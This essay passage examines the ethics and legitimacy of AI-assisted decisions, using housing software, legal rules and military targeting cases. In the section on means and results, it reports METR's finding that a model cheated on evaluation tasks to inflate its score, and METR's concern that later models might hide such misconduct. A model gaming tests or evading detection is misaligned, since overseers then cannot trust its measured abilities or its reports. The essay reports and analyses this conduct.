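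The evidence on blame is mixed. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, in which blame depended on whether someone had broken a norm, not on whether the offender was human or machine. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites research in which people blamed a human more than an AI for the same harmful act. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80 per cent of participants thought that a drone pilot and two artificial agents should all launch a missile strike, but they blamed the pilot and the machines differently. The paper's explanation is that people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command, which can justify the pilot's actions.

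So the finding about accidents has the most support, and there is no settled pattern for dilemmas. Neither shows how people ought to judge.

### The case for judging machines by results

A doctor may face the ventilator choice only a few times in her career, so her results depend heavily on luck. If she chooses badly 5 per cent of the time, she still has a better than one in three chance of getting 20 choices right in a row. Software with the same error rate that decides 10,000 cases will almost certainly get between 4 and 6 per cent of them wrong, so its record, unlike hers, closely reflects how well it chooses.

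Intentions also matter less when we judge a machine. We ask what a person intended partly to predict what she will do next, and partly because blaming someone who meant well seems unfair. If a machine has a long record, that record is usually a better guide to what it will do next, at least while its task stays the same. There is also little reason to think that harsh judgement is unfair to present systems. The company that built the housing software may have meant well, but good intentions alone don't get anyone housed.

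The consequentialist argument supports judging a machine by its whole record, but the participants in these experiments were judging single accidents. Someone who condemns a machine for one terrible result, without asking how often people cause the same result, is showing outcome bias, not following that argument. Hidalgo thinks we tend to compare AI with perfection, but a consequentialist would compare it with how people perform.

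### What a consequentialist has to count

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, set out what the view asks of people who build machine-learning systems. Its simplest form, act consequentialism, tells a decision-maker to choose, from the set A of possible actions, the action a whose consequences c have the greatest value v:

a* = the a in A that makes v(c) greatest

When the consequences are uncertain, the expected value replaces v(c), where c means all the consequences for everyone. To include the future, Card and Smith multiply the expected value at each later time t by γᵗ, where γ is a number from 0 to 1, and add up the results. If γ is 0, only the immediate results matter, and if it is 1, the distant future counts as much as today. Rule consequentialism applies the same test to general policies. Under it, people should follow the policy that would do the most good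 overall.

Card and Smith use this to criticise the usual tests of whether an algorithm is fair. A bank might check, for example, that it approves the same share of older and younger loan applicants. That test covers only the applicants, sets γ to zero and treats one statistic as the only thing of value. The bank would pass whether the loans helped people start businesses that support a whole neighbourhood or left them with debts they couldn't repay. They also consider the effects of replacing many human decision-makers with one policy, which a comparison of error rates can easily miss.

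The paper acknowledges that the approach has limits. There is no agreed way to compare one person's well-being with another's, or to predict effects far into the future. Judging decisions by what the decision-maker had reason to expect also seems to excuse anyone who understands the world poorly. The paper concludes that choosing v is a political act.

### When a total hides a wrong

Two versions of the housing software might each leave applicants outside for a total of 1,000 nights. With one version, 100 people spend ten nights each outside, while with the other, one man spends nearly three years there. If we only add up the nights, the two versions are equally bad.

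A consequentialist can reply that the office added up the wrong thing. If each further night outside does more damage than the one before, the man's loss is far worse than the other hundred losses combined, and v should reflect that. Card and Smith mention such adjustments but think most of them undermine the simplicity that makes utilitarianism attractive.

The adjustment accounts for very large losses, but a person can also be wronged when the loss is ordinary. If the software refuses a woman because of her religion and gives the room to a man who needs it just as much, the number of nights spent outside is the same as if it had chosen her, yet she has a complaint that the total doesn't reflect. The consequentialist can reasonably add discrimination to the list of bad outcomes. But on that view, a system that discriminated against her to prevent two similar cases elsewhere would have done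 the right thing, even though her complaint would be just as strong.

### When rights rule out the best total

Many philosophers explain her complaint by saying she has a right. In Card and Smith's terms, a right removes some actions from the set A before anyone compares results, so the office must choose the best remaining action.

Respecting people's rights can lead to worse outcomes. With full staff review, the housing software wrongly refuses 340 people a year. Suppose the office could secretly buy location data showing where applicants' phones are at night, and that this would cut wrong refusals to 200. If each wrongly refused person spends 100 nights outside, the data would prevent 14,000 nights outside a year. Someone who thinks applicants have a right not to be secretly tracked must tell the office not to buy the data, even though 140 more people a year will then sleep outside.

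Card and Smith discuss whether to kill one patient to save five, and give the standard consequentialist reply. They think it is obvious why nobody would want such a policy once we count all its results, even if killing the patient may look best when we count only the immediate ones. The same reasoning applies to the housing case. People hiding from a violent partner would stay away from an office that tracked phones, and if 140 people with nowhere to sleep did so, the whole gain would disappear.

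That reply depends on the public finding out. If the office could keep the tracking secret, an act consequentialist would have to approve of it, even though each applicant would have just as much reason to object. Rule consequentialists have a better answer, because a general permission for public offices to track people secretly would invite leaks and abuse, even if this office kept its own tracking hidden. Defenders of rights, for their part, must explain why these particular limits are worth 14,000 nights on the street. The office should at least look for a way to avoid the conflict, such as asking applicants whose claims are in doubt to share their location openly, although someone who needs a bed tonight is not very free to refuse.

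### When the means predict the next result

A good result reached by forbidden means is also a poor guide to later results. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR says a model cheats when it improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

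The treatment of those attempts changed the result enormously.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

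Someone who looked only at the scores would have credited the model with more than twenty times the time horizon the standard method gives. An employer who relied on that figure might give the model work it can't do, or find that it breaks rules at work too. The rule-breaking is less certain, because METR believes the wording of instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

A consequentialist can accept all of this, because a forbidden shortcut is evidence about future consequences. Strictly, the model had produced a good score without a good result. But accepting the point means giving up the idea that a good record is enough, because the record may look good only because of how someone measured it. The housing office, for instance, may be able to trace only those refused applicants who left a telephone number. If its supplier trained the software to reduce the errors that the office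 records, the software might refuse more people without a number, and recorded errors would fall while more people slept outside.

A record with no known misconduct would not settle the question either. METR was partly reassured that the model's misconduct was visible, because this suggested OpenAI could detect worse misconduct. METR says it might worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

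### Two systems with the same results

Finally, suppose the office tests two systems that grant and refuse rooms to exactly the same people. The first uses the application form and a telephone call. The second uses location data that the office buys without telling anyone, which in this case brings no improvement.

An act consequentialist has no reason to prefer either system based on last year's figures, and has to ask what else will follow from using each one. The data might leak. The second system may also make new mistakes, such as refusing a man who sleeps in his car outside his sister's house because his phone appears to be at her address. If more people start living like that, the two systems will no longer have the same results. But if the consequences were always identical, the act consequentialist would have to say that it makes no moral difference which system the office uses.

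Even then, a rule consequentialist would reject the second system, because a policy of allowing secret tracking would do harm in general. Someone who believes people have a right not to be secretly tracked would say the system wrongs all 10,000 applicants, including those who got a room. Social contract theorists ask which rules people would agree to if they did not know what position they would hold in society. Such people might accept checks they knew about, but would be unlikely to agree to secret ones that helped nobody. They might also demand a fair procedure for its own sake.

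The manager who signs the refusals has a more immediate reason to prefer the first system. If a refused applicant asks what decided his case, she can tell him what was on the form and what he said on the telephone. With the second system, she would have to admit that the office had been tracking his phone.

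## What makes a machine-assisted decision legitimate

An applicant who learns exactly what decided his case may still object that the office had no authority to decide it. Suppose a man applies for a winter heating grant. By law, a county welfare board awards these grants, but the city's housing office shares a database with the board, and the office's software rejects his application. He gets a letter containing only the words "not eligible". He earns slightly more than the limit, so the board would have refused him too.

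The refusal is correct, but it is illegitimate for two separate reasons. The housing office had no power to refuse him, and nobody explained the refusal to him. Fixing one fault would leave the other. If the board had sent the same two-word letter, the right body would have decided, but he still could not tell whether it had read his payslips properly. If the housing office had sent three pages of accurate reasoning, he would know that he earned too much, but the board would still have to decide his claim. Courts in many countries can set aside a decision that an office had no power to make, without asking whether it was right.

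The example assumes that the refusal was correct, but the man does not know this, and neither does the next applicant, who earns less than the limit and gets the same letter. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want clear powers and explanations, because they help people catch mistakes. The two main accounts of legitimacy disagree about whether there is any other reason to want them.

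### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known version of the first account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception because it holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. An authority is normally justified if those people are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves.

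Raz's example is an arbitrator who settles a dispute between two people, which fits the two farmers with a field to divide. Each farmer has reasons that bear on the division, such as what his family needs, who dug the well, and the value of staying on good terms. The arbitrator must decide on those reasons and not on his own interests. Once he has ruled, the farmers should not reopen the argument and treat his ruling as one more reason to weigh, because they went to him to end it. The ruling binds them even if he put the boundary slightly in the wrong place, but not if he was drunk or had taken a bribe.

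This test does not require the authority to be human. Whether a machine passes depends on whom it directs and how well they would do without it. The housing office's caseworkers have a reason to house people with nowhere to sleep. Before the office corrected the tenancy rule, the software alone did more harm than they did, so they would have done worse by obeying it. After the correction, the software did less harm than they did, so they would do better by obeying it than by deciding without it.

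However, caseworkers who reviewed the software's decisions did better still. Raz thought people should stop reweighing the reasons because someone who keeps overruling a better judge usually loses the benefit of having one. These caseworkers make better decisions by overruling the software, so they should treat it as an adviser, not an authority. Whether software has authority could differ from person to person. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Similarly, software might have authority over a caseworker in her first week but not over one with twenty years' experience.

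Raz's account is harder to apply to applicants, but it counts their moral reasons as well as their selfish ones. A man who could stay with his brother seems to do worse by his own reasons if he accepts a refusal, yet he also has a reason not to take a room from someone who would otherwise sleep in a doorway. If the office's system assesses competing needs better than he can, he has reason to accept the answer. On this account, a woman whom the system refuses by mistake also has reason to accept it, unless the mistake is clear.

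Raz calls a mistake clear when people can see it without redoing the reasoning, whatever its size. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though it may be wrong by very little. An error of thousands may go unnoticed until somebody repeats the whole sum. A caseworker can therefore treat software's decisions as binding and still reject a refusal that relies on a date of birth in the future, because she can see that error without judging the case afresh.

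Two of Raz's other conditions restrict machines more. In a 2006 article he added that authority is justified only where deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself, so even a very accurate program could not have authority over whom someone marries. He had argued in 1985 that an authoritative directive must be, or at least be presented as, somebody's view of what people should do. A score of 0.31 is not anyone's view, but if the office adopts it as the basis for its decision, the decision expresses the office's view, and any authority belongs to the office.

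The service conception can explain part of what went wrong with the heating grant. If two offices both ruled on grants, people would not know which to follow, and Raz thought that political authorities generally need the effective power to settle such matters. The conception has more trouble explaining what was wrong with giving no reasons. An arbitrator can be worth obeying even if he never explains his rulings, and the same seems true of a system that sends two-word letters but has an excellent record.

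### Reasons, equal treatment and a chance to object

The political philosopher David Estlund asked people who think that experts should rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On procedural accounts of legitimacy, the answer depends partly on how decisions are made. People are owed reasons, equal standing and a way to contest the result, even when these would not improve it.

Equal treatment involves more than equal error rates. Suppose a city lets householders argue with a planning officer in person but gives homeless people only a web form. Even if both arrangements produce equally few mistakes, the city treats only the householders as worth talking to.

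The philosopher Seth Lazar applies this kind of account to computer systems that institutions use to exercise power over people. In his view, an institution must use its power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and be the right body to hold that power. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of the community be able to work out whether the institution meets those standards. An institution can satisfy this requirement only if it can explain its decisions, including the tools behind them.

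On Lazar's account, decision-makers owe explanations to the whole community, not only to the person refused. An applicant can use her letter to check whether the office got her tenancy right, but it won't tell her that 200 other women were refused for the same reason. A journalist or councillor who can see the rule and the totals might notice that at once.

John Danaher made a related argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), six years before he defended handing over tragic choices. An "algocracy" is a system in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. Danaher borrows the form of Estlund's problem: if public decisions have better and worse answers, and algorithms find the better ones, there seems to be a case for letting algorithms decide. But people may then be unable to take part in the decisions or follow how they are made, and Danaher thinks a procedure is legitimate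 only if people can do both. He considers two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the better results. Or they could accommodate the algorithms by improving their ability to follow and challenge them. He doubts that either will work without sacrificing other things we value.

Chatbots seem to make accommodation somewhat easier because they can explain a benefits rule in plain words at any hour. But they can also write an equally plausible letter that gives the wrong reason for a refusal. An office that uses a chatbot to write its explanations should check them by changing the cited fact and rerunning the case to see whether the decision changes.

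The two accounts disagree about a system that has an excellent record but gives no reasons for its decisions. Raz's main test would let people obey it, and Lazar would reject it. A refused applicant, however, has reason to trust the record only if somebody independent has checked it, and the checker needs to know what counts as a success for the system. Raz's service conception therefore also supports a good deal of publicity about the system as a whole, which narrows the disagreement. It does not clearly support a duty to explain each decision to the person it affects. I would not want to give up that duty for decisions about housing or liberty, but anyone defending it has to appeal to what the office owes the applicant as well as to the errors that explanations catch.

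### The claimed right to a human decision

Some writers think that explanations, equal treatment and appeals are not enough, and that people have a right to have a person decide their case. To test this claim, suppose the housing office has improved its software. It now makes fewer errors of both kinds than caseworkers do in every group of applicants the office has checked, and each letter truthfully states which facts decided the case and what would have changed the result.

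John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, supports such a right for some decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) he contrasts medical diagnosis, where a patient might reasonably care most about accuracy, with criminal sentencing, where it also matters how a court reaches the sentence. He values, among other things, the reciprocity between a defendant and a human judge, who belongs to the same community and could one day be on trial herself.

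This objection would hold even if the software were more accurate and its explanations fuller, because a court still could not try software. But the objection is most persuasive about punishment, in which a community condemns one of its members. It is much weaker when an office compares a man's earnings with a published limit.

Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people have any such general right. He limits the question to decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare claims, bail and hiring. He thinks machines will often make fewer errors than people in these decisions. American courts treat accuracy mainly as a property of a whole system, so an individual cannot demand a human decision merely because the machine might be wrong about her.

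He also questions whether people show more respect than machines do. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her within minutes and may dislike her. She might find software less humiliating. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) recounts his point that officials often give no explanation, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. These examples are weaker support than he needs, because another court has usually explained its decision before the Supreme Court turns down an appeal, and many people think the police should have to justify street stops.

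Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The system must at least avoid relying on flawed data and meet the usual standards of performance. The improved housing software would probably satisfy him. But he does not think machines should make decisions with an ethical element, so he could accept software that estimates a patient's chance of survival but not software that chooses whether to count lives or years of life.

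Huq gives the example of Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was corrected only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Improving the software would help later applicants, but Taylor needed someone to reopen her case. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, Huq warns that adding human review to an algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. That may be true when reviewers second-guess every case, but it is less likely when someone like Taylor appeals, because she brings a fact that the machine did not have.

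### The dignity objection

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that handing high-stakes decisions to an AI can degrade people even if it always reaches the conclusion human experts would have reached. She has in mind people whose role already gives them duties to the person concerned, such as a doctor with a patient or a judge with a defendant. She lists Huq among the supporters of a right to a human decision, but he rejects such a right.

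Susienka's argument about the person judged relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which everyone is owed simply as a moral agent. She thinks that when a hospital refuses a patient life-saving treatment, somebody should make that judgement about him in particular, understand what it means for his life, and tell him. She calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI system cannot do it, because it has no self-awareness and does not share our vulnerability. A doctor who merely reports the system's output does not do it either.

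The person deciding loses something too. Like Danaher, Susienka worries that people will get out of practice, but she also fears that they will stop feeling responsible for how their society treats its members. She adds that a judge who has to apply a harsh law to the defendant in front of her has a chance to ask whether the law is right. Danaher hopes to relieve the doctor of the burden of deciding, but Susienka thinks the doctor owes it to her patient to bear it.

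Susienka designed the objection to hold even if the machine is perfectly accurate, and it does. A full explanation does not answer it either, because nobody has taken responsibility for the decision. But two of her supporting points are weaker. She objects that software judges people by statistics about others, which she thinks reveal nothing about an individual case. But a doctor's estimate of a patient's chances also comes from earlier patients, and it would be reckless to ignore it. A human decision does not guarantee recognition either, since a caseworker who signs forty refusals in a morning bears very little moral weight for any of them.

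Acting on Susienka's argument would also leave some people worse off. On the housing office's figures, returning from the corrected software to caseworkers alone would add 12,000 nights that people spend outside each year, and sleeping outside undermines dignity too. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has suffered biased treatment might prefer it. She would let public debate decide which choices need protection.

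A person might be able to bear the moral weight of a decision without working out the answer alone. Susienka objects that a doctor who reports a system's output has not endorsed it as her own judgement. That objection is much weaker if the doctor reads the case, could refuse to follow the system, and tells the patient herself. Susienka doubts that reviewers will often refuse, given the pressure on them to agree. This practical worry is serious, but it is a reason to give reviewers more time and protection before giving up the machine's accuracy.

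Public opinion can't settle whether a machine-assisted decision is legitimate. In The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese suggests that people may one day claim a right to a machine's decision, particularly if they would otherwise wait years for an official's. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and takes it as a sign of how little they trust one another.

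### The person on the other side of the desk

Much of this dispute concerns who should decide. In a May 2026 preprint, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji argues that theories of human oversight also concentrate on the wrong person. They focus on whether the judge, doctor or caseworker relies too heavily on the machine, but Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

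A housing caseworker might carefully review the software's refusal of a woman who has left a violent partner, and confirm it because the rule treats a tenancy as a home. The caseworker's oversight was good by the usual standards, but the woman still has no way to object to the rule.

Ji finds a similar limit in research on recourse, which studies what people could change to get a different result. The woman might learn through recourse that she would qualify if she took her name off the tenancy. Recourse would not give her a say in whether the office should count a tenancy she can't safely use.

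Ji makes this argument only briefly, in a paper mostly about life-changing choices such as careers, and does not test it. Letting applicants "reshape" the rules is also a demanding standard. If every applicant could rewrite the rule for her own case, the office would have no rule, and people who argue well would get the rooms. It is more reasonable to let applicants reshape rules together, for example through a tenants' panel that can force the office to reconsider one. Ji notes a warning from critics of such schemes that consultation can make a system look respectable without giving anyone power over it.

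### What the law requires

European data protection law comes closest to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

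Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word left a loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. When a bank refused an applicant, SCHUFA could say it had only supplied a number, and the bank could say its staff had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned that applicants would otherwise lose Article 22's protection, because the agency would not be treated as having made the decision and the bank could not explain the score.

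The court went further in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month. It held that she could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with a machine's help, including some that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits. Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation, not to a different decision-maker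 or a fresh decision.

American law has developed more piecemeal. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that courts may not use a risk score as the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. California went further for workers on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027, according to The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

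The employer must also notify the worker that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result, and must name a contact for questions. The notice does not have to give the reason for the dismissal, although the worker can ask for a description of her own data. The Act does not define "primarily", but once somebody shows that an employer used a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

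The Act gives workers less than its sponsors first proposed. Successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced a copy of the worker's last 12 months of data with a description, and dropped a provision that let workers sue for damages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. A union contract can waive the protections if it does so explicitly and guards against algorithmic discrimination. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) adds that a broader bill Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

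Supporters appealed to dignity as well as accuracy. In a statement from Senator McNerney's office, a union leader urged Newsom to sign the bill to "protect the dignity of work". The Act mainly requires a check on the evidence. A manager could satisfy it by comparing the output with a personnel file, without speaking to the worker she dismisses. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a separate California measure, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

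### Conditions for a legitimate decision

An office can check a proposed use of AI against these conditions. Nobody has shown that all of them are necessary, and the disputed ones matter most when a decision affects someone's liberty, health or home.

1. The body that uses the machine has the power to make this decision. This is widely accepted, and the housing office failed it when it refused the heating grant.
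2. People do better by their own reasons, including their moral reasons, if they follow the decision than if they decide for themselves. This is the core of Raz's account. Whether it is enough on its own is disputed.
3. The matter is not one that people ought to settle for themselves. The principle is widely accepted, but its limits are disputed.
4. The office treats the people affected as equals. This is widely accepted, although people disagree about which kinds of error it must equalise.
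5. The person affected learns the reasons that actually decided her case. How much she is owed is disputed, and Huq points out that officials often give no reasons.
6. Outsiders can find out how the system works as a whole and how well it performs. Lazar requires this, but how much an office must publish is disputed.
7. The person affected can correct the facts and appeal to someone who can change the result. The need for some appeal is widely accepted. Whether a human must hear it is disputed.
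8. The people affected can challenge the rule as well as its application. This is disputed, and is more plausible as a power for groups than for individuals.
9. A person makes the decision or endorses it as her own. This is the most disputed condition. Tasioulas and Susienka defend a version of it for some high-stakes decisions, and Huq rejects it as a general right.

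## How much speed to accept, and how much time people need to stand by a decision

A caseworker who wants to stand by a refusal as her own decision needs time to read the file, and the applicant may be sleeping outside while she reads. So the office has to decide how long a delay to accept for this review.

### Weighing review against delay

Review is worth its delay when

harm from errors it corrects − harm from errors it adds > harm of waiting

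The second term accounts for reviewers sometimes overruling decisions that were right. In the housing office, people lose 64,000 nights of shelter a year with the software alone and 37,200 with full review. Suppose the reviewers reverse 300 wrong refusals and 60 wrong grants. They also refuse 40 people the software had rightly given a room, and give rooms to 20 people who could have stayed elsewhere. If each wrong refusal loses 100 nights and each wrong grant loses 20, the reviewers prevent 31,200 lost nights and cause 4,400, so review saves 26,800.

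That is about 2.7 nights for each of the 10,000 applications. If each day of delay means one more night outside for every applicant, full review is worthwhile only if it delays each decision by less than 2.7 days. But 4,000 of the applicants can stay with a friend or relative while they wait. If only the other 6,000 spend an extra night outside for each day of delay, the limit rises to about 4.5 days.

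The limit can also fall as the software improves. Correcting the tenancy rule removed 200 wrong refusals. If the reviewers had been catching all of those, review now saves only 6,800 nights and is worth a delay of less than 0.7 days. The office should recalculate the limit after each correction.

Suppose instead that staff glance at each file for 20 seconds, and that this corrects 5 per cent of both kinds of error. The glance saves 3,200 nights, or about 0.3 per application, so it is worth doing if it happens at once. But 0.3 of a day is less than eight hours, so a file that waits overnight for its glance loses more time than the glance saves. Full review saves about 2.4 more nights per application than a glance, so the office should prefer it even to an immediate glance, unless it takes more than 2.4 days longer.

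### When an error cannot be undone

A wrong refusal means 100 nights outside only if nobody reverses it. If every wrongly refused applicant appealed and got a room after a week, each wrong refusal would mean seven nights outside. If instead one wrong refusal in 100 ended in a death from cold, and the office counted a death as 10,000 nights outside, each wrong refusal would count as 200 nights on average.

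| Full review when a wrong refusal | Nights saved in a year | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| is reversed within a week | 2,620 | 0.3 days |
| stands | 26,800 | 2.7 days |
| stands, and one in 100 is fatal | 52,800 | 5.3 days |

The first row is too optimistic for most offices, because some people give up after a refusal. If half never appeal, review is worth a delay of about 1.5 days. The figure of 10,000 nights is arbitrary, and many people would refuse to choose one, but any large figure has the same effect. Review is worth a longer delay when it prevents irreparable harm.

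Waiting can do permanent harm too. An applicant can freeze to death during a five-day review, so the office has to count deaths caused by delay as well as deaths caused by deciding too quickly.

Sometimes one option leaves the other open. Doctors can start a ventilator and stop it later, but they can't start it after the patient has died. A daughter deciding for her mother can therefore gain a day or two to think by agreeing to a short trial of treatment. But if the mother would have refused the ventilator, she spends those days on a treatment she didn't want.

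### When review corrects nothing

Under the rule, errors are the only reason to accept a delay. If the software became so accurate that reviewers never found a mistake, the rule would justify no delay at all, though a caseworker might still want ten minutes with each file.

She would have some good reasons. After ten minutes she can tell a man why the office thinks he could stay with his sister, and answer him if he disagrees. If she only glances, she can cite the software's record but say very little about him. The ten minutes also give her a chance to ask whether the rule itself is right, which Susienka values in judges.

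Some choices depend mostly on how someone weighs the options, and checking the facts again won't settle them. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes a hypothetical case in which intelligence has located a commander responsible for scores of deaths. A strike on his compound would be lawful, but the compound is close to a site of great cultural importance, and he is in secret ceasefire talks that took months to arrange. Then he prepares to leave. Somebody has to decide whether to strike and answer for the result. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should.

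The objection is that when a decider takes more time, other people usually bear the consequences. If caseworkers held every housing file for a day to form their own reasons, and this corrected nothing, people with nowhere to go would spend 6,000 more nights outside each year. A caseworker would have to tell a man that he slept in a doorway so that she could understand his file, and she could hardly stand by that. The time she needs has value, but it does not justify avoidable harm to him. Someone who waits a month before following a chatbot's advice to leave her job is in a different position, because she bears the consequences of waiting herself.

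Often people can act quickly and still get the time they need to stand by a decision. The caseworker can give the man a room tonight and read his file tomorrow. Or, before the next rush, staff can spend a quiet week studying the rule and a hundred old cases, so that they have their own reasons for trusting the software.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Military targeting is the hardest case, because a wrong strike is irreversible and a delayed one can also cost lives.

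In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, even though they knew the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. +972 noted in a later article that these were not fully autonomous weapons, since people signed off the strikes.

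In The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2024) summary, the Israeli military replied that the data was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. The military told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems, but judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The 20-second figure comes from a few officers describing their own practice, and nobody has published a measured average.

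If the testimony is right, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked were wrongly identified as militants. Checking only that a target is male would not catch the error when the person is a man. If an hour's check had caught half of these errors, it would have spared 50 people, and ten analysts working ten-hour days could have finished all 1,000 checks in ten days. Whoever settled for 20 seconds should be able to say what harm those ten days would have done. The delay may do great harm when the target is a fighter about to fire a rocket, but the officers said that many strikes hit suspects in their own homes. The error rate also leaves out relatives and neighbours who die when the program has identified the right man.

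The Conversation, citing a Guardian report based on the same sources, quotes an officer who said the system "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes. If he had only 20 seconds for each strike, finding them easier to carry out doesn't show that he could have defended them.

### The school in Minab

The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System in its 2026 war with Iran. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose and co-ordinate strikes, and according to War on the Rocks it ran Anthropic's Claude. Staff once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that Maven reduced much of this work to minutes, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

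War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per decision. That figure describes the campaign's pace but does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because several teams can work at once and may have started days earlier.

On that first day, 28 February, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times, citing unnamed officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, reports that two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the dead at 168. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, in Gulf News, notes that there is no final count.

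The evidence that the building was a school is very strong. The building stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, but satellite images show that by about 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from December 2025 with people visible in front of the school. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found no evidence of military use of the school. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

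The officials blame several smaller failures. American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The order for an overwhelming first day then left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether such a review would have flagged the problem.

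AI's role in this is disputed. The officials say some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that former officials blame people and old data rather than AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that people kept the final decision on what to strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that no published evidence shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school.

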